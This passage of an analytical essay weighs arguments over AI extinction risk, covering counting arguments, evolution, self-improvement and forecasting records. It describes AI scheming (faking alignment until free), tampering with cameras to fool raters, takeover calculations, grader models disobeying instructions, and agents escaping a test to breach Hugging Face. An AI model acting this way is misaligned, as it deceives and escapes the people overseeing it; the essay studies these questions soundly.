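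An image generator only has to produce typical faces, though. People want advanced AI to do better than its examples, and that usually means searching for whatever gets the highest score. When researchers take a network that recognises faces and search for the image it scores highest, the result doesn't look like a face at all. The network scores ordinary pictures accurately but gets a few strange ones badly wrong, and the search finds those.

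A little algebra shows when small errors are safe. Let U be the real value of an outcome to people and V the value that the AI assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If a is the outcome that is really best and b is the one the AI thinks is best, then:

U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε

If outcomes are worth between 0 and 100 points and an AI's estimates are never off by more than one point, it will choose an outcome at most two points worse than the best. Grace is right about errors that are small for every outcome. But an AI could also judge a million outcomes perfectly and give 150 points to one that is worth nothing. Its average error would be tiny, yet it would choose the worthless outcome if it searched thoroughly.

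Training could plausibly produce errors of this second kind. If people reward an AI when a situation looks good to them, it may learn to value how situations look rather than how good they are. The two usually match closely, but an AI that can tamper with the cameras people rely on could make a bad situation look good. More training examples won't necessarily help, because the people who rate them would also be fooled. A system that searches less thoroughly is less likely to find a bad outcome that looks good, so Grace's case for tolerating small errors is stronger if she is also right that useful systems need not be single-minded.

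She also mentions a possible exception, in which training produces a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its developers' values until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's values could be almost anything, so a close match to the training examples would not be reassuring.

This objection weakens step 2. Someone who had treated every imperfectly aligned system as dangerous, but now thinks half of them would be close enough to aligned to be safe, should halve their estimate. Someone who expects mostly camera-type errors or pretence shouldn't lower theirs much.

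### Is it worth taking over the world?

Grace argues that even an AI with the wrong goals might have little interest in power. She would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe would probably help her find it. But gaining that control would take so much effort and so many resources that she never considers it. She thinks nearly all human goals are like this, and asks why an AI's goals should be different.

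Whether an advanced AI would seek control depends on how much it can get by cooperating. Suppose cooperation would get it a share c of what it could achieve with total control, and a failed takeover would get it nothing. Trying to take over is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than c. An AI that wants to run a warehouse well might get 95% of what it wants by cooperating, so it would need a better than 95% chance of success. An AI that wants to fill the universe with something might get less than a millionth of what it wants by cooperating, so it would try even with a one-in-a-million chance.

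Grace also points out that an AI with short-term goals has less use for power. Someone who cares most about winning their current chess game shouldn't use their clock time to raise money for better training. Companies may rarely want an AI to plan a century ahead, since most people don't plan that far ahead themselves. But if a takeover could succeed within a year, an AI that planned only a few years ahead would have time to benefit from it.

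Grace tests the basic argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly human values, they seek power, and they can do things far beyond any individual. They cause real problems, but hardly anyone expects them to end the human race. The usual reply is that corporations consist of people, who have other loyalties and coordinate badly, and that a corporation can't keep making itself more intelligent. These differences may well answer the objection, but, as Grace says, the argument for extinction has to include the premise that AI would lack those limits, because bad goals and a desire for power are evidently not sufficient.

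These arguments affect step 3. Suppose a forecaster put the risk of extinction at 10%, assuming that every powerful misaligned system would seek control. If the forecaster now thinks there is only a 30% chance that at least one such system will have goals that make an attempt worthwhile, the estimate falls to 3%. A much lower estimate is harder to justify, because it requires more confidence that even the most ambitious system anyone builds will lack such goals.

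### Counting possible goals

One common reason given for expecting training to produce the wrong goals is the counting argument. Carlsmith used a version of it in a later report on scheming. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals, because it scores well in training only if it wants roughly what the developers reward. A schemer, which behaves well in order to gain power later, can score well with almost any goal. On this argument, there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

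Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. There are vastly more ways for a network to memorise its training examples than to generalise from them, because a network that only memorises can give any answer on new examples, while one that generalises has to get those right too.

They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair is:

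19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

About 10^430,096,561 possibilities give the right answer to all 992 examples. The share of these that also get at least half of the other sums right is so small that standard high-precision software rounds it to zero. Yet the network learned to do sums it hadn't seen.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fail to generalise, by rewarding them for doing badly on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data, and their internal settings were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training passes by many such bad solutions and ends at one that generalises.

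Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often. But a die could in principle come to rest at any angle, and applying the rule to every angle would make balancing on a corner far too likely.

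The importance of weighting shows up in a small example. Suppose 1,000 goals would all produce good behaviour in training, and only one of them is the goal the developers intended. If training is w times as likely to reach the intended goal as any particular one of the other 999, the chance that it does so is:

w / (w + 999)

With equal weights, the chance is 0.1%. It rises to 1% if w is 10, and to about 91% if w is 10,000. Without an estimate of w, the number of bad goals is almost useless for judging the risk.

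### What does training favour?

Defenders of the counting argument mostly accept this, and say they never meant to give all goals the same weight. One commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* argued that a proper count already favours simple behaviours. Suppose 100 bits (ones and zeros) determine how a network behaves. If 20 bits are enough to specify some behaviour, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 settings produce it. A behaviour that takes 30 bits to specify has only 2^70 settings, about a thousand times fewer. The rule for addition is much simpler than a long list of arbitrary answers, so this count predicts that networks will learn to add. But the simplest goal may be a terrible one, so the count doesn't predict that networks will learn goals that match people's.

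The commenter also thought that training might not correct bad goals the way it corrects bad arithmetic. A network with the wrong rule for addition eventually gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it. But a capable schemer gives the right answers whatever its goals, so its answers may never expose it. The commenter accepted, however, that scheming takes extra computation, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. Training that favours quick calculations would therefore discourage scheming, but nobody knows how strongly.

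The history of machine learning offers some support to both sides. Before deep learning, many experts wrongly thought that networks with more adjustable settings than training examples would just memorise the examples. But generations of researchers had also worked to find methods that generalise, and discarded those that didn't. They could see failures and try again, which may not be possible with a system that hides its failures.

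Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI would have the hidden goal that scheming requires, and prefer to treat goals as a way of summarising behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many possible treatment plans and picks the one that a second network considers least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. That plan would be useless, but it wouldn't involve blackmailing the hospital's managers. The example shows that searching hard for a high score need not lead to scheming. It is less reassuring about systems that predict the consequences of their actions, and they concede in a footnote that a real system would probably search in a more complicated way.

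Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less". Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify a figure that low. Suppose someone would give scheming a 10% chance without the argument and 30% with it. If the argument is worthless, they should return to 10%. Lowering that to 0.1% requires other evidence, strong enough to divide the odds by about 110. Belrose and Pope do offer some reasons, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that nobody can stop it. But they give these reasons only briefly, and a very capable system might learn to make such changes anyway.

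According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a counting argument holds only if there is no strong reason to expect training to pick out the rarer kind of goal. The two sides disagree about whether such a reason exists. Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relied more on a vaguer version of the argument. In that version, there seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope replied that people once made the same argument about models memorising their training data.

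Scheming is only one way step 2 could come true. A forecaster whose P(doom) is 20%, with 15 points from scheming and 5 from everything else, would still be at about 5% after agreeing completely with Belrose and Pope. Pope's own estimate in 2023, the year before the essay, was around 5%, fifty times the essay's figure for scheming.

### Is evolution a good model of training?

Yudkowsky often cites human evolution as a real example. Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, but it eventually produced people, who mostly don't care about copying their genes. They use contraception, and they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer that would tempt hardly anyone: to be killed and have their atoms used for a being that will spread their genes as effectively as possible. If AI training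 resembles natural selection, it could produce a very capable system that pursues goals its developers never chose.

Pope thinks evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain and determines what it finds rewarding, but each child has to learn almost everything else from scratch. Training an AI directly adjusts the connections that store what it has learned, including any values it has. Evolution also had no way to make early humans value genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Human values, by contrast, appear constantly in the text a language model learns from.

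Yudkowsky argues that evolution prepared people to want honey and freshly killed gazelle, but that ice cream, when it appeared, suited their taste buds better than either. Pope answers that people like ice cream because they eat it and find it rewarding. He compares ancient hunters and modern children to two classes that had the same teacher but different lessons. It is therefore no surprise that they want different things. A trained AI put to work, in his view, is like a single class after it leaves school. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy, partly because they often use reward systems that were themselves trained and that nobody fully understands.

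In another essay, Pope argued that the sudden growth of human abilities is no evidence that AI will make a similar leap, because it had a specific cause that doesn't apply to AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one development in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to everything else. By that standard, forecasters would have to discard most reference classes. This objection seems right, but it shows only that the analogy provides some evidence.

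Some critics use the analogy with evolution to argue the opposite. There are over eight billion people, so perhaps evolution aligned people rather well with spreading their genes. But for most of human history, people had little power over their own biology. The relevant test for AI is how a system behaves once it has many more options, and people with more options often choose to have fewer children.

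MacAskill takes a position between the two. He thinks evolution is a good illustration that developers don't automatically get what they trained for, but a poor guide to how hard alignment will be. A quick calculation supports him. If evolution were a perfect reference class and had failed in the only case on record, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 2/3 chance of failure next time. That is high but far from certain, and the differences Pope points out are reasons to reduce it.

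If the analogy fails, how far a forecaster should lower their estimate depends on where they started. Suppose two people had both treated the analogy as evidence that multiplied the odds of catastrophe by ten, and both now decide it is no evidence at all. Someone at 95% should fall to about 66%, because their odds drop from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1. Someone at 20% should fall to about 2.4%.

### The book and its reviewers

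Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. Several of the book's critics already took AI risk seriously.

Clara Collier reviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) for Asterisk, a magazine with many effective-altruist readers. Her review, *More Was Possible*, described the book as less coherent than their earlier writing, with premises they hadn't fully explained. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she said she would agree with a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance we might all die". She objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that current techniques will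 necessarily fail, which is much harder to establish than the claim that they might fail.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) is harsher, complaining that the book's central claim, that AI will have alien preferences, rests on an analogy with evolution instead of evidence, and that its authors offer no theory that anyone could test with data. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a milder criticism, since an unsettled question could still have a frightening answer. Kraus also recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Some of Yudkowsky's confidence therefore comes from expecting people to respond badly, which the technical arguments about goals can't confirm or refute.

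MacAskill said he was disappointed in the book. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, much as Soares had argued against Carlsmith, that MacAskill's more hopeful view requires many things to go right, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will. The reply also accuses him of trusting the builders of superintelligence to use it wisely. MacAskill strongly denied this, because he expects people to mismanage the future even if they solve alignment. He wants society to try many different safeguards, and thinks the book comes closer than he does to relying on a single approach.

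The disagreement is partly about persuasion. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a split between MIRI and "incrementalists", who favour a moderate and cautious approach. Each side sincerely believes its position, and also thinks its message will work better with the public. That may explain why people who agree the danger is serious spent so much effort arguing over whether it is nearly certain.

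The reviewers' objections mostly concern step 2, and they matter most for the highest estimates. Someone who put the chance that current techniques would fail at 50% instead of 99% would roughly halve their estimate of catastrophe given superintelligence, but it would still be far above every survey median. None of these objections would bring anyone's estimate close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

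### What do trained models actually do?

Experiments can show, at least for existing AI systems, whether training produces goals that the developers didn't intend. In a 2023 study, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this.

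A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* cited this study as a reason for optimism about training. Countless odd rules would have fitted the few altered games, but the AI learned the intended one. The same commenter noted that language models follow instructions in many languages even when their instruction training was in English. A pessimist can reply that the researchers had to know what was ambiguous before they could fix the ambiguity, and that this AI was far too simple to hide anything.

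More recent evidence comes from models that understand much more about what they are doing. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things, but the reviewer later added that a report from Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. The models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time when told that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when told that a positive judgement would.

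A grader who followed the instructions would have given similar marks both times. The models apparently put sparing someone from punishment ahead of the instructions, which supports the claim that training can produce preferences nobody asked for. But many human examiners might have done the same, so the result also fits Grace's and Pope's expectation that systems which learn from people will end up with human-like values. The models might even have been imitating a kind character in a story, without any lasting preference of their own.

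Suppose someone puts the chance that advanced AI will have dangerous goals at 10%. If they think such a result is one and a half times as likely if AI will have those goals as if it won't, their estimate should rise to about 14%. If they think the result is equally likely either way, they have no reason to change their estimate.

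## Why do sceptics doubt that AI could take over quickly or kill everyone?

An AI with dangerous goals would still have to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. Sceptics give three main reasons to think it would fail: AI is unlikely to leap far ahead of everyone in a short time, even a very capable system would gain power over the real world slowly, and killing every human is extremely hard. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the other two, and they don't all lower the same estimate.

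### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Thorstad on a sudden leap

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that outdid people at all such tasks could design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky made this idea central to the case for AI risk, and in late 2008 he debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI, if it could rewrite its own code, might go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small improvements by many people, who copy and trade each other's work. He thought a project with a good idea would gain a lead, but the rest of the world would catch up before that project could take over.

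Hanson also thought AI could bring rapid change. In an article the same year, he suggested that machines able to do human work could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to between a week and a month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one system would pull away from all the others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of AI development, describes a case between their views. If organisations share their improvements, progress across the industry can feed on itself even when no single organisation's progress does. No single AI would be in charge, but people might have just as little time to respond.

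More recently, David Thorstad, the philosopher who put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at one in five million, challenged the leap in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), focusing on how much growth it requires. In one model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 calculation that world population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth trend continued, which it didn't, because population growth slowed.

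He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the last tenth, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics also set limits.

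Thorstad's fifth reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in ability. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in Elo ratings. However, a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent, because every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. Neither Elo ratings nor odds of winning show how much ability an AI would need to outwit people.

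Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the arguments for a leap. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing much. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that rapid growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad (2022), a working paper with the same title, called the growth assumptions "implausible", but the published abstract calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" fits his argument better, because he shows that the leap lacks good evidence but doesn't rule it out.

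### How strong is the feedback?

A simple model shows what the dispute about growth depends on. Suppose that doubling research effort improves the efficiency of AI software by r doublings, where twice the efficiency means getting the same result from half the computing power. If AI does the research, more efficient software means that the same computers can run more AI researchers. The r doublings of efficiency become r doublings of effort, which produce r² further doublings of efficiency, and so on:

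r + r² + r³ + …

If r is 0.5, the rounds add a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total never exceeds one doubling. For any r below 1, the total is r/(1 − r), which is 4 doublings when r is 0.8 and 9 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, there is no limit. This sum leaves out time. In fuller models, an r of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth, and each doubling comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, AI researchers keep making progress, but at a falling percentage rate.

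Ideas can get much harder to find without pushing r below 1, as Thorstad's example of computer chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research productivity fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much effort to keep up the pace, which is a little over four doublings. That makes r about 5. Chips didn't cause an explosion because people, not chips, supplied most of the research effort. So for Thorstad's argument to work, returns must diminish steeply enough to push r below 1, or something other than software must hold research back.

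Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback for AI. They estimate that software efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an r of about 1. But today's AI does only part of the research, so they multiply r by two more numbers. One is how much research productivity rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. The other is how much the index rises with software efficiency, which they put at 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Progress then accelerates without any extra people or computers only if each point adds about 15% to research productivity, because:

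1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research 15% more productive. The real gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. At 9%, the product is about 0.6, so one doubling of efficiency would lead to about 1.4 further doublings before the effect ran out.

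This conclusion is sensitive to how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues also cite lower estimates for the main stage of training, from 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort still triples every year, these imply:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
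|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% is already enough. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the top of the range technical workers reported to METR, the gain would be about 4% a point and would fall short in every row. AI progress probably isn't accelerating by itself yet, but it could be fairly close. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

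An acceleration might also be brief. If software already uses its chips at half their maximum speed, research can at most double its speed. Some improvements only help very large models, so progress might stall until companies had built more computers. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and note that several prominent researchers think agents have picked only the low-hanging fruit. The gains might also be largest in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could improve quickly at those without getting much better at running a company or winning a war.

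The developers sound more confident. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

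These figures are evidence that AI is doing more of the research, but Clark's prediction could come true without an explosion. Even if an AI builds its successor alone, each improvement may still be harder than the last. Full automation would remove the shortage of human researchers, so the outcome would depend much more directly on r, and nobody knows whether r is above 1. Two of the economists behind the estimate wrote in a note for METR (2026) that it was very loose and meant as a first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

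Suppose a forecaster gives a sudden leap a 30% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% with a leap and 5% without one:

(0.30 × 40%) + (0.70 × 5%) = 15.5%

If Thorstad persuades this person that the chance of a leap is only 3%, their estimate falls to about 6%. Most of the remaining risk comes from gradual progress, which his argument about growth doesn't rule out. None of Carlsmith's six premises requires a leap.

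### Power may spread more slowly than ability

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of P(doom) estimates, think that even very fast progress in AI would change the world slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. In slides based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan divides this change into four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI in it. Individuals start to use the products, for example to make simple apps, and finally organisations and societies adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can require new laws or agreement among people with conflicting interests.

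Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by redesigning itself. One obstacle is that institutions can take a long time to adopt something useful. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. Individuals can be slow too. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

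Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can control an AI without aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers already limit what a program can access, monitor it and build in ways to halt it, and defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. A reader can accept their argument about the economy but doubt this one, because OpenAI, with some of the best engineers in the field, failed to keep its own agents inside a test.

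Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to take jobs gradually, but a weaker reason to expect a misaligned AI to gain power gradually. Adoption measures how much people choose to hand over to AI, and a system that breaks into computers doesn't need their permission. Adoption has also been very fast inside the AI companies, where it matters most for self-improvement. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August.

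Scott Alexander largely agrees that adoption takes time, but he expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. The personal computer took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where it was useful. In *My AI Opinions*, he gives even odds that once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will actually be doing half of them in less than ten years. He also gives even odds that AI will go from that same starting point to being smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields in under four years. On those numbers, superhuman AI would probably arrive while offices were still adopting human-level AI, and it could then help with its own adoption by doing the work of an IT department. He thinks adoption could take longer mainly because of regulation.

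In a related objection, *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Part of the disagreement comes from the label "normal technology". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook, and asks what people would be left to do. People in such a world could be seriously disempowered even if it took 50 years to arrive.

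Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In that case, they say, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. So it makes more sense for a forecaster who finds them convincing to give their view a weight, perhaps 70%, and keep a separate estimate for the case where it fails, than to lower an estimate slightly.

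### Who knows how a takeover would go?

Some people who trust the superforecasters' low numbers argue that a takeover is partly a geopolitical question, because forecasters have to estimate whether an AI would win a struggle with governments, armies and ordinary people. Machine-learning researchers know how software develops, but that knowledge is little help in judging wars, supply chains or how states behave in a crisis. Superforecasters have spent years on such subjects. In a CNN article republished by Scripps News, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said that "precious few AI people" know anything about nuclear weapons.

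This is a fair reason not to defer to AI researchers on the whole question. But superforecasters earned their record by forecasting conflicts between groups of people, which have many historical precedents. They have no such record for a struggle with something that might copy itself thousands of times, work without sleep and design new technology. AI researchers do have an advantage in judging how capable the AI would be, although nobody has much expertise about systems that don't exist yet. The best forecast would probably combine the two kinds of knowledge. The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped for such a forecast but didn't get one.

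### Killing everyone is hard

Even a disaster much worse than any in history would probably leave survivors. If something killed 99.99% of the 8.3 billion people alive today, about 830,000 would remain. The 2022 tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, which would require killing about 99.99994% of people. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, including people on remote islands, in polar stations and on submarines, and groups with almost no contact with the outside world.

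Physical obstacles make the task harder still. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told CNN that making a biological design work requires many steps to go right in the right order, and most attempts fail. He added that chemical weapons are rare, even though information about them is public, because laws and supply controls are effective. Heidy Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are separate from the public internet. Unlike a human attacker, an AI also needs electricity, chips and repairs. For now people provide all of them, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon shut down.

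In *Exaggerating the Risks*, a series on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad argues more broadly that effective altruists' estimates of several dangers, including climate change, engineered pandemics and AI, go well beyond the evidence they offer. If he is right about the other dangers, readers have some reason to distrust the same community's figures for AI. It can't be a strong reason, because a hostile AI, unlike those other dangers, might seek out survivors.

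Soares argues that a much more capable AI would find a way around the physical obstacles. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. One weakness of the comparison is that the beginner knows the rules and has thousands of past games as evidence. Anyone who doubts that a leap will happen can also doubt that AI will ever be so far ahead. But the comparison does show that ruling out every listed method doesn't rule out extinction.

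Soares also thinks extinction could happen without any plan to kill. If escaped AI systems aimed to run ever more computers without regard for people, they might make the world uninhabitable for humans. People have driven many species to extinction this way, by taking their land. The AI would first need robots that could build power stations, factories and more robots. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his deadlines for selling a humanoid robot, so these robots may be a long way off. But a system that already controlled the world's governments could wait for them, and could then take centuries to spread to the last islands.

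Sceptics expect people to have plenty of warning. They think an AI would probably cause smaller disasters, or try to seize power and fail, before any system could succeed, and that governments would then respond, as they did after nuclear accidents. The argument depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose winning permanent control takes ten times as much ability as causing a disaster no one could ignore. If ability doubles every year, AI would take about 3.3 years to get from the lower level to the higher one. If it doubles every month, AI would take about 100 days, less time than most parliaments need to pass a law. A scheming system might also give no warning, in which case the warnings would have to come from weaker or more reckless systems.

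### Disempowerment needs no extinction

Conquerors have rarely killed everyone they ruled, and an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control. One way to reach Alexander's point of no return is for AI to control so much of the government and the economy that people can no longer work together to change course. Everyone might still be alive, and some might be richer than ever. If they could never regain control, most writers on the subject would still call the outcome an existential catastrophe.

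So the difficulty of killing everyone can lower an estimate of extinction a great deal without making the future much safer. Suppose a forecaster gives a permanent AI takeover a 20% chance and at first thinks half of such takeovers would end in extinction. The arguments about islands and supply chains then persuade this person to reduce the half to 5%:

| | Extinction | Survival without control | Total |
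|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After | 1% | 19% | 20% |

The estimate of extinction falls by a factor of ten, but the estimate of existential catastrophe stays the same unless the same arguments also make a takeover less likely. They might do so to some extent, because an AI that can't credibly threaten mass killing has less to bargain with, and one that depends on people to run its power stations can't ignore a general strike. But an AI could also gain control without weapons, through persuasion, money or useful services.

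How bad the surviving 19% would be is partly a question of values. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. If 40% of the cases with survivors count, the forecaster's total falls from 14% before the change of mind to 8.6% after it:

10% + (0.4 × 10%) = 14%

1% + (0.4 × 19%) = 8.6%

The difficulty of causing human extinction will be quite reassuring to people who think humans could live well under a benevolent machine, but hardly reassuring to those who think losing control forever is nearly as bad as dying out.

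## Do forecasting records and recent events favour either side?

Nobody can yet check a forecast about AI taking over by 2100, but many of the people who made one also made forecasts with earlier deadlines. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first batch of these from its 2022 tournament. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views more than theory would, and the attack was a chance to test this.

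### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. (The institute counts 172 questions in all, apparently because many of the original 59 had several parts.) They covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, and green technology. AI improved faster than either group had expected, and superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

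| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the four results probabilities about two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. If the results were unrelated, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same general improvement in language models led to all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. Treating them as a single result with a typical ratio gives odds of about 3 to 1.

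The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of their success on AI may therefore come from a tendency to expect a lot of change in their own field.

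Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

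These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. But the no-change rule can't help estimate the risk of extinction, because it would always give a probability of zero.

### Does short-range skill transfer?

Tetlock argues for trusting forecasters with proven records. Harford recounts that Tetlock noticed early on that many experts made vague predictions and rarely had to answer for them. Tetlock instead defined outcomes precisely, set deadlines and waited to see which forecasts were right. People who did well in one year of his tournaments tended to do well in the next, so luck can't explain all of their success. They also had habits that ought to help with any subject, such as starting from base rates and revising often. Specialists whose forecasts have never been scored can't offer similar evidence of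 good judgement.

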